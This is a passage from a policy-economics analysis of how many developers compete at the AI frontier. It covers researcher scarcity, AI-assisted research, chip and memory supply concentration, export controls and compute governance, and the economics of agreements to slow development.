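Epoch AI's list of five developers is based on computing capacity, which is a sensible way to judge who could train the next leading model, although having the chips doesn't guarantee a good one. The field may be smaller if judged by results. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, argued in September 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated progress at the frontier, citing their mathematical results, revenues and benchmark scores. If the frontier includes every developer within six months of the best models, there are more than five, since David Bellamy puts the Institute of Foundation Models about six months behind.

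The effect of the criterion is easiest to see with a single ranking. In November 2024 Korinek and Vipra used a public leaderboard on which people chose the better of two models' answers. As with chess ratings, the difference between two models' scores gives the chance that one beats the other. OpenAI's best model led with 1,340 points.

| Greatest allowed distance from the leader | How often users would prefer the leader's answer at that distance | Developers that qualify |
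|---|---|---|
| 37 points | 55% | 2 (OpenAI, Google DeepMind) |
| 54 points | 58% | 4 (also xAI and Anthropic) |
| 73 points | 60% | at least 5 (also Meta) |
| 154 points (the original GPT-4) | 71% | 16 |

Raising the limit from 55 to 58 per cent doubles the count, although few users would notice the difference. Sixteen developers had passed a level that only OpenAI had reached 20 months earlier. However, the leaders may be much further ahead on very hard problems. The leaderboard measures which answers people like, and people may not notice differences in ability on those problems.

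A strict criterion for counting developers can make agreement look easier than it is. If only two developers count, two signatures are enough, but the companies left out have the chips to catch up while those two hold back. Epoch AI's five are therefore a better starting point than Alberto's two for an agreement to slow frontier AI development.

### Who has entered and who has left since 2022

xAI's rise is the clearest evidence against the idea that high costs keep newcomers out. Elon Musk founded the company in March 2023, and within 17 months its model Grok-2 ranked among the top three on the leaderboard. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign of how open the frontier was "for someone willing to spend the requisite amounts". But few founders are as rich as Musk or own a social network that can supply training data.

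Meta's first Llama model, released in February 2023, was clearly behind the frontier, and Meta let outsiders use it for free. Meta could afford this because it earns its money from advertising and had no AI model sales to lose. By late 2024, its best model was close to the leading ones. The free-entry formula does not account for a company like this, because it assumes that every firm has to recover its costs by selling the product.

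DeepSeek had a rich backer too, the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, which set it up in 2023. Its entry shows that a developer could get close to the frontier without belonging to a large technology company. Governments have also funded new developers, as the United Arab Emirates has done with Bellamy's institute.

The departures came from companies without such owners. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, and paid the start-up $650 million for a licence. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google DeepMind with Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra believe that the rising cost of leading models was an important reason for all three deals. The deals left fewer companies making their own decisions about AI, while the researchers continued their work at larger ones.

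Something similar happened in agricultural biotechnology. Many small start-ups did the basic research in the 1980s. Sheldon writes that in the 1990s, making a successful crop came to require several kinds of intellectual property, and large companies bought the start-ups that owned them. From 1998, six companies ran more than 80 per cent of American field trials of genetically modified crops. AI hasn't reached that stage, but AI start-ups have also become divisions of large companies, and even xAI now belongs to SpaceX.

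These cases support a narrower version of the premise that high costs leave few developers: costs have made it very hard to compete at the frontier without a rich owner or investor. OpenAI and Anthropic began as start-ups, but OpenAI relied on money from Microsoft, and Anthropic on money from Google and Amazon. However, many large technology companies, billionaires and governments could pay for a developer, and enough have done so to replace the start-ups that left. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of developers close to the lead rose even though costs also rose.

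### What has kept several rivals alive

Capital is probably the most important reason that more developers survive than current sales would support. A firm in the free-entry model has to cover its costs, but OpenAI keeps operating despite heavy losses. Investors are paying for a share of a market they expect to become far larger.

Renting compute makes it easier for new developers to enter because less of their cost is sunk. Polo describes the theory of contestable markets, in which even a monopolist has to keep its prices low if a rival can enter, sell for a while and leave without losing what it spent on equipment. The cost of AI chips is easier to recover than that of most factories, since their owner can rent them to someone else, as SpaceXAI already does to Anthropic. But the frontier is less contestable than the rental market suggests, because a developer can't resell its failed experiments,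 an old model soon loses its value, and long supply contracts like Anthropic's are hard to leave.

Customers can switch between models fairly easily, which helps newcomers find their first buyers and keeps prices low. OpenAI cut the price of generating a given amount of text by 92 per cent within 20 months of GPT-4's release, and Korinek and Vipra reported that the leading developers' prices barely covered the cost of serving customers. Not everyone switches, though. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which sold products based on OpenAI's models, still took 69 per cent of spending on generative AI.

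In the long run, easy switching could reduce the number of developers because it leaves each one less profit to cover its fixed costs. In the model that Polo describes, customers who respond more strongly to quality mean a higher γ, and so fewer firms. Easy switching and plentiful capital are therefore not independent reasons to expect many developers. Easy switching helps newcomers win customers, but without investors to cover their losses, it could also drive the weaker ones out.

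Korinek and Vipra point out that early digital platforms also lost money for years before most failed and the survivors began to earn large profits. If AI follows the same pattern, the number of frontier developers will fall when investors lose patience, which could happen even if training costs stop rising. But a new company with enough money could then rent or buy the failed developers' chips.

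## Scarce researchers, and AI that does research

A newcomer that bought a failed developer's chips would still need people who could train a frontier model on them. Part of that skill is engineering, which includes keeping thousands of chips working on one job for weeks and noticing early when training goes wrong. The other part is judgement, which AI researchers often call taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results.

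Good judgement is worth a lot of money because experiments use so much compute. At OpenAI in 2024, a team that could learn the same things from half the experiments would have saved more than $2 billion. Someone who has spent years at a leading developer also remembers many ideas that didn't work there, so a company that hires them needn't pay to test those ideas again.

### How scarce the researchers are

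Public staff counts give only an upper limit on how many people have this skill. In early 2026, Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* put the workforce of each leading American developer in the single-digit thousands, and many of those employees don't do research. The staff numbers in Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) also didn't separate researchers from people in operations.

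The supply of researchers can grow, though. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that frontier developers' total staff grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. Even if many new employees work in sales, the companies have probably taught a good number of people to do frontier research.

The most experienced researchers can still command very high pay. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Altman was describing a competitor's offers, and few people could expect one that large. But at that price, signing bonuses for 50 researchers would cost as much as the $5 billion cluster in the earlier example.

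Staff accounted for up to half the development cost of the older models that Cottier and colleagues examined. That share has probably fallen since, because headcount has grown more slowly than spending on compute, and pay per person would have had to rise steeply to offset this. A shortage of suitable researchers can still keep a newcomer out even when staff are a small share of the cost, since a company with plenty of money may not find anyone to hire.

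### Teams that leave

Researchers can also leave and start their own company. Anthropic is the most successful example. Dario Amodei and several colleagues from OpenAI founded it in 2021, and it now earns more than OpenAI.

Inflection AI and Character.ai, whose deals with Microsoft and Google ended their independence, had similar origins. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman helped start Inflection in 2022, and it trained its own models and released a chatbot. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 and founded Character.ai, which built a popular service for talking to invented characters. All three teams had the skill to build competitive models. The clearest difference is that Anthropic kept getting enough money for compute, first from investors and then from customers.

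Staff departures complicate any agreement among developers. A leading company can promise to slow down, but it can't make that promise for employees who later leave. A slowdown might even encourage some of them to go, if they would rather work at full speed elsewhere. They would know many of the leading company's methods, and their new company would not have signed the agreement.

### Two predictions about AI researchers

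If AI can do research, the shortage of researchers may stop mattering. On one view, anyone with enough chips could then compete at the frontier, because a newcomer could rent a capable model to do the work of researchers it couldn't hire.

The opposite prediction is that the leading developers will extend their lead. AI researchers run on chips, so the developer with the most chips can run the most AI researchers. Hyperdimensional predicted that each leading developer's effective workforce would grow to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. The leaders can also use their best models before anyone else. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Peter Wildeford's point that AI companies have internal models more powerful than those they sell. Cunningham and colleagues warn that even a small gap in technical skill between companies could become a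 large gap in capability if AI starts to speed up its own development.

The cost of AI labour gives some support to both views. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI agents a day in October 2026, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. At that rate, a newcomer with 500 researchers working 250 days a year would pay $300 million a year, less than Grok 4 cost to train. But the top tenth of OpenAI's researchers by usage each used at least $23,000 a day, about twice as much as a month earlier. At $23,000 a day per researcher, the newcomer would pay nearly $2.9 billion a year. The same work costs OpenAI less because it doesn't pay its own profit margin.

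### How far researchers can replace compute

Which of the two predictions is right also depends on whether extra researchers, human or AI, can make up for having fewer chips to test ideas on. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity is above one, the inputs are substitutes, and plenty of one can compensate for a shortage of the other; if it is below one, they are complements. At zero, they work only in fixed proportions. For example, a firm with ten taxis gains nothing from an eleventh driver on the same shift.

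Whitfill and Wu combine research compute, K, and researchers, L, into a single amount of research effort. If both inputs start out equally important, their formula is

effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity. When σ is one, the formula becomes the square root of K × L. The table shows the effect of adding researchers without adding compute for experiments.

| Elasticity | Research effort with 10 times the researchers | Research effort with 1,000 times the researchers |
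|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a developer can't more than double its research effort by running more AI researchers. To go further, it would need more chips for experiments.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, so they measured how far the companies had moved towards using more compute per employee. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means compute and researchers are easy to substitute for each other.

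They then accounted for experiments growing along with the models. If an idea needs testing at close to full size, the useful measure is the number of large experiments a company can afford, and the price of one large experiment has risen faster than pay. This measure gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without more large experiments.

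The data are too limited to show which result is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. They also assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, and warn that both estimates could be wrong if the ratio changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The lower figure may fit the frontier better. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for the first stage of training by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale, but only 1.5 at small scale. Developers that can only afford small experiments may therefore miss some of the most valuable improvements.

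OpenAI asked its researchers, in two separate questions, what share of their team's compute and what share of its people they would give up to keep their AI agents for three months. The median answers were 30 per cent of the compute and 40 per cent of the people, so losing a given share of compute would apparently hurt them more than losing the same share of staff. If that is true elsewhere, AI that does research would help a newcomer with plenty of chips much more than one with few.

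Some research tasks may also remain beyond AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a range of tasks that complement one another. AI can improve by becoming cheaper to run or by becoming able to do tasks that previously only people could do. Cheaper AI helps less and less once all the remaining tasks need people. The talent barrier would then shrink to the tasks AI can't yet do, which a newcomer would still have to hire people for.

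### Which parts of the skill AI can supply

AI is already very good at choosing experiments when somebody else has set the problem. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this separately from programming by limiting the model to proposing experiments and interpreting the results, while another AI agent wrote the code and ran it on a single H100 chip. At least two human experts attempted each of the eight tasks under the same conditions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

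This is the best evidence that AI could let newcomers enter the field, because outsiders can use Opus 5.5. But the tasks gave quick, clear feedback, and they ran on a single chip, so they didn't test the skill of managing a very large training run.

OpenAI's records cover more of the work. Its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent of those that involved launching one and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. A newcomer could therefore use AI to watch a large training run but would still need experienced engineers to set it up.

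People still supply most of the important ideas too. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the central ideas behind the company's two latest models. However, one specialist in the first stage of training said an agent had suggested important ideas.

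Agents do worse when they have to decide for themselves what is worth pursuing. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment that gave agents the research questions from two unpublished papers and six days to write a paper on each. The original researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day, and when reviews found problems, they added caveats instead of trying something else. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that they spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of the $3,000 available for running the models. Two papers are a small sample, the reviewers knew that AI had written them, and the main runs used an older model than Opus 5.5. Still, knowing when to abandon a failing idea is a large part of what makes experienced researchers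 valuable.

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently devised. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. Among those that had not seen the human method, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of its improvement and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Two newer models came closer but had already learned about the method. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran a similar test without internet access, and none of the models found a fundamentally new method. The models differed greatly in how they chose experiments, carried them out and interpreted the results. Those differences matter to a newcomer that must rely on public models while its competitors use better private ones.

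Estimates of how long AI can work alone vary widely. METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risk, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In November 2026 METR reported that the time horizons of public models had risen from about one hour in March 2025 to as much as 27 hours, and were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

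AI manages much shorter tasks in everyday work inside the companies. Naam calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that it reaches 80 per cent success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Requiring 80 per cent success instead of 50 explains only part of the difference, since METR's own 80 per cent figure for a leading model in early 2026 was four hours. Real tasks are also messier than test questions, and a specialist who knows the code can finish in minutes what takes another programmer much longer. On Naam's figures, a newcomer would need skilled people to check its agents' work almost continuously, but that need could shrink quickly if METR's trend carries over to ordinary research.

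### Whether AI is speeding up the leaders

METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026 as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research, and ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause.

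Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the company said the confidential details could speed up other developers. Naam points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of its acceleration to higher spending and other inputs.

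The other leaders report less dramatic changes. OpenAI tracks its progress with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. iXBT reports that OpenAI's score has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year for the whole frontier since late 2024. Google DeepMind said in October that its progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code. It credited its latest gains to more compute and organisational investment. A month later its new chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He also named Google's computing infrastructure and custom chips among its advantages, which a newcomer using rented AI researchers would still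 lack.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated that progress would keep accelerating without more staff or chips only if each additional point on the Epoch index raised research effort by at least 15 per cent. They put the actual effect at about 9 per cent, based on a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI had made them four times as productive. The models had improved by 16 points over the period, and 16 successive increases of 9 per cent amount to roughly a fourfold gain. The engineers probably overestimated their gains, so the true figure is probably lower. But Cunningham and colleagues made the calculation before METR published its review, and they think the effect has been growing.

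Even a speed-up that falls short of that threshold could change how many developers stay at the frontier. Suppose a leader and a follower each gain 14 points a year, and the follower is seven points, or six months, behind. If only the leader doubles its pace, after a year it is 21 points ahead, and the follower needs 18 months to reach the level the leader has at that point. If both double their pace, the gap stays at seven points, which the follower can cover in three months. So AI that does research reduces the number of frontier developers if the leaders keep the benefit to themselves, and helps followers keep up if they can use AI that is nearly as good.

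It could also make it harder for another team to leave a developer and start a rival, as Anthropic's founders did. People who leave a company take their knowledge with them, but they can't lawfully take its models' parameters. As more of a developer's research ability comes from a private model, a departing team can reproduce less of it. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal by the time AI lets it make two years of progress in one. The team could still rent a public model, but its prospects would depend on how far that model was behind the private one it had left.

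## Concentration in chips and data centres

A team that leaves one AI developer to found another needs chips from the same suppliers as existing developers. Only a few companies can make those chips, and this would still be true if the number of developers doubled. The chip supply therefore affects coordination separately from the number of developers. A developer that refuses to join an agreement still can't train a large model without chips, and the suppliers could count the chips, report who has them or refuse to sell. A government can order a few suppliers to take these steps more easily than it can find and supervise every developer.

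### From lithography machine to data centre

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon wafers with light, and the finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light. In 2024 *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* reported that a single Dutch company, ASML, made all the lithography machines that use this light. The technology took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Other machines might be able to produce high-end chips, but much less efficiently.

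ASML's customers include foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. Taiwan's TSMC took 72.5 per cent of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to 金融界's *TrendForce：二季度全球前十大晶圆代工厂合计产值接近534.9亿美元 再创新高* (2026), and orders for AI chips kept its advanced production lines full. Samsung had 5.9 per cent and China's SMIC 5.4 per cent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These shares include simple chips for televisions and laptops. TSMC's share of more advanced chips was even larger, at about 90 per cent in 2020, and Samsung made the rest. Samsung has money, long experience and advanced factories, yet it remains far behind, so a newcomer would presumably need many years to catch up.

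AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips placed close to the processor. Three companies supply nearly all of it. In the second quarter of 2026, South Korea's SK hynix had 50 per cent of the revenue, Samsung 33 per cent and the American company Micron 18 per cent (the total exceeds 100 because of rounding), according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026). SK hynix had 58 per cent three months earlier, so the three can take sales from one another quickly.

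It is hard for a fourth company to join the three that supply high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, tests each supplier's memory before buying it in bulk, and also requires the supplier to show that it can make large quantities with few defects. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix has won two-thirds of Nvidia's next-gen high-bandwidth memory orders* (2026) attributes SK hynix's success largely to its record of producing memory this reliably in bulk.

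Demand from AI has made all kinds of memory scarce. High-bandwidth memory is a form of DRAM, the working memory found in almost every computer. DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost five times as much as a year earlier, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026). Higher prices account for most of the increase, since unit shipments rose only about 4 per cent from the previous quarter. Buyers now compete for supplies instead of haggling over price, and the manufacturers' main new factories won't start production until 2028. So even a newcomer with plenty of money may have to wait behind customers with long-term contracts.

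China's CXMT is the most likely fourth supplier. It had 9 per cent of the DRAM market in the third quarter, behind Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). With a second factory in Beijing, it expects to process about 600,000 wafers a month, close to Samsung's current output, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026). But CXMT has grown by selling ordinary memory, mostly to Chinese customers, and hasn't yet shown it can match the high-bandwidth memory in the best AI chips.

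More companies design AI chips than can manufacture them. Voronoi's *Ranked* gives Nvidia 65.5 per cent of the computing capacity that five leading designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. From the same data, Google had about 22 per cent, AMD and Amazon 5 per cent each, and China's Huawei 3 per cent. Google and Amazon could enter because they had the money to develop a chip and enough work for it in their own data centres. But new designers still need a foundry and a memory supplier, so they mostly compete for the same scarce production capacity.

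The finished chips go mainly to very large data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google had the most because of the chips it designs itself. A large data centre can cost billions of dollars, and its owner also needs permits and a supply of electricity.

Google and Meta both develop frontier models and own data centres, and Google rents chips to Anthropic. If governments relied on cloud companies to enforce a limit on training, Google would be policing Anthropic, one of its main competitors, and would learn a good deal about Anthropic's plans.

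### The case for governing AI through chips

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* makes the fullest case for using the chip supply to govern AI. Its 19 contributors, from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, compared compute with the other things a developer needs:

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium |
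| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Made by few suppliers | High | Low | Medium | Medium |

Compute is detectable because large-scale training takes thousands of chips in one place. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling and networking. Clusters have also become bigger because developers' use of training compute has grown much faster than chips have improved.

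A good is excludable if its owner can stop others from using it. Chips are excludable because whoever holds one can disconnect a user. Time a chip spends on one customer's work is also unavailable to other customers. Data and algorithms are different because anyone who has a copy can make more. In the 1970s the United States government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed.

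Compute can be measured more directly than a research team's skill, because an inspector can count chips and look up how fast they run. Few companies make the machines, the chips and the memory, so a government can find out where most of the hardware went by asking those companies.

According to the paper, governments could use this information and control to see who is able to train a powerful model, influence who gets compute and for what purpose, and stop developers who break a rule. The paper compares this to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which restricts the ingredients of chemical weapons as well as the weapons themselves. Controlling the use of finished models would be harder, since running a single copy may take only a few dozen chips and a thief could run a stolen copy in secret.

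The contributors disagreed about which measures would be desirable, and they warned of threats to privacy, leaks of commercial secrets and concentrated power. They wanted controls to exempt small-scale computing. They also acknowledged that some dangerous specialised models need little compute, so controls on large clusters would miss them.

### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Its foreign direct product rule also applies American export law to many goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. In December 2024 the government added controls on high-bandwidth memory and extended the rule to chipmaking machines that contain any American chip. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, the extension covers virtually every chipmaking machine in the world. The United States can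 therefore restrict what Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean companies sell.

The US government has changed its policy on AI chip exports several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced worldwide licensing for AI chips, but in May the Trump administration decided not to enforce it. Chinese companies could then rent advanced chips in countries such as Singapore and Malaysia. In January 2026 the government began to consider sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which was about 18 months behind the company's best chip, in return for 25 per cent of the proceeds, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026).

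Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* reports that by May officials had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. Approval didn't guarantee a sale, because Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese chips. According to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*, Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, then announced in November that it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason.

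Under a rule in effect since 19 November 2026, a data centre anywhere in the world needs an American licence if it uses chips covered by American export law to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. Data centres that already do this have 90 days to get a licence. Remote access to rented chips supplied 24 per cent of China's AI compute, by one estimate in Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*. The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements.

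The limit equals the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips would take about 15 months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP and 37 years to repeat Grok 4's final training run. A Chinese developer could try to get around the limit by renting a little from each of many data centres, so the rule adds together the capacity of data centres that share work. It also covers chips used to train a model for a restricted company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

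The rule may be changed or struck down. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issued it, had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had also supported a bill to give it power over such rentals, which Congress has not passed. This history could support a legal challenge. The bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

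These controls do not limit how many chips an American developer can buy. They may help American companies that want to slow down by holding back Chinese rivals that might otherwise overtake them, but they do not make those companies slow down.

### Compute thresholds and reporting

Lawmakers also use compute to decide which developers have to meet safety requirements. The European Union's threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, and California's 2025 law, SB 53, uses 10²⁶. Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) says the American export rule of January 2025 required a licence to export any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, unless its developer had published its parameters. The government never enforced this requirement and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

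The European and Californian thresholds trigger duties such as assessing risks and publishing safety information, but they don't cap the compute a developer can use. Kumar and Manning forecast that a fixed threshold will cover more models every year. This wider coverage may help enforce common standards, but it makes the threshold a poor guide to which developers are at the frontier.

Governments have recently begun to demand more information about where chips go. Under the November rule, suppliers that use the exception for American companies in the five countries must send the Bureau of Industry and Security detailed monthly reports. Exporters must find out whether a foreign data centre has Chinese customers and keep records of how the data centre checks for them. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if the data centre fails to provide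 enough information, exporters must treat this as a warning sign and resolve it before going ahead. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) set out similar procedures for foundries and companies that package chips, and the November rule tightened them. Malaysia plans to make data centres disclose the chips they import and the power they use.

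*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* proposed that cloud companies and developers report the compute used for training, and suggested an international register of chips. The American export rules require neither. Europe's AI Act requires developers to notify the authorities when a model's training compute crosses a threshold, but it relies on the developers' own figures, which regulators could check against reports from cloud companies.

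### Checking an agreed limit

If developers agreed to limit their training, each would want to know that the others were complying. Counting chips can sometimes show this. A company with 10,000 H100s, for example, would need nearly three years to repeat Grok 4's final training run, so an inspector who had counted the chips would know that the company could not complete a run of that size within a year, without seeing any of its code.

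This wouldn't work for the largest developers. OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents could in principle do the same run in six days, and OpenAI needs many of them to serve customers, so an inspector would have to know what the chips were doing. Gan's scenario is even harder to enforce, because it limits capability research while allowing safety research and service to customers, and all three look much the same from outside the data centre.

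The best-developed tool in commercial use checks where chips are. Nvidia announced on 30 November that foreign companies specialising in renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies a chip's identity and location. Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 processors, a small fraction of those in use. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites. These measures could show that a chip had moved to another country, but not that its owner was training a forbidden model.

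More ambitious proposals would build limits into the hardware. Chipmakers could restrict the connections between chips so that buyers couldn't combine them into a very large cluster. They could also design chips that need approval from several parties before starting a risky training run, or that report what kind of work they are doing without exposing the details. In 2024, some ideas for governing compute were already being piloted, while others still needed basic research. Chips already in data centres wouldn't have these features.

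### How much control the suppliers really have

Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million of them. If all sales of new chips had stopped then, those three could still have increased their computing power roughly fourfold by renting or buying everyone else's chips. A halt to sales would therefore take time to slow the leading developers, and they could still repeat any training run they had already done. The November rule partly avoids this problem because it applies to chips already installed abroad.

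Outsiders' counts of this stock are uncertain because, according to Epoch AI, companies don't disclose exact sales of most chips. Suppliers have better records but lose track of chips after resale. *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială* reports that American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro in March 2026 over the alleged diversion of about $2.5 billion worth of technology to China. At the $50,000 per chip assumed in the earlier cost example, that sum would buy about 50,000 H100-equivalents, half the cluster needed for Grok 4. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed smuggling took place. He said no single company could stop it, because Nvidia sells to computer makers who then sell to others.

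China is also building a supply chain that American rules can't easily restrict. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026) cites an estimate that the country will have compute equivalent to 1.7 million H100s by the end of 2026, about what OpenAI alone had a year earlier. Huawei's small share of shipments suggests that most of this compute still depends on foreign designs or factories. But Huawei expects to finish its next AI chip in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. SMIC's revenue rose by 20 per cent in one quarter, though much of that came from ordinary electronics. Huang has long argued that export controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the argument is plausible, since controls give Chinese buyers a reason to support domestic suppliers even when their chips are worse. The controls are effective because chip supply is concentrated, and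 they will have helped to end that concentration if those suppliers succeed.

Changes in how developers use compute could also weaken governments' ability to regulate AI through it. As methods improve, developers can get more capability each year from the same amount of compute, so a fixed limit restricts them less. A rule aimed at very large training runs also misses the smaller experiments that take up most research compute and the extra computation that some models use for each answer. If governments lowered the threshold in response, they would have to supervise many more companies and would lose some of the advantage of dealing with a few.

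Suppliers earn money by selling chips, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Washington against strict export controls for years. Nvidia tightened its own policy only when Congress was about to question him. The current shortage makes such restrictions easier for suppliers to accept, because American companies may take the capacity Chinese customers give up. The restrictions will be harder to accept once new memory factories open and ease the shortage. A slowdown by all the leading developers would hurt suppliers more, because no other customers could replace so much demand. Suppliers are therefore unlikely to enforce a slowdown unless a government makes them.

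Of the six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026, only Nvidia mainly sells chips. Google also designs them but earns most of its money elsewhere. The accord's commitments concern AI models, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026), so signing it doesn't oblige Nvidia to track chips or withhold them from anyone. Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) notes that Nvidia's Jensen Huang has played down fears of runaway AI. ASML, TSMC and SK hynix, which would be at least as hard to replace as Nvidia, didn't sign.

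## Why small groups reach and keep agreements more easily

Chip suppliers are unlikely to enforce a slowdown unless a government makes them, so without government action, developers who wanted one would have to hold each other to it. Economists know this problem mainly from collusion, in which companies agree to keep their prices high. Each company does well if all of them keep the agreement, but does even better if it alone breaks it. Small groups reach and keep such agreements more easily, though how much more easily depends on how quickly members notice cheating and whether they can talk to one another.

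### Who pays for a shared benefit

The economist Mancur Olson made the best-known argument about group size in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a benefit reaches every member of a group, whoever pays for it, a member will pay for it alone only if its own share of the benefit is larger than the whole cost. Suppose a piece of safety research costs $10 million and would save the industry $30 million. With two equal developers, each would save $15 million, so either would gain even if it paid for all the research. With five, each would save only $6 million and would rather wait for another developer to pay. A group with one very large member is more likely to get the benefit, because that member may have enough at stake to pay alone.

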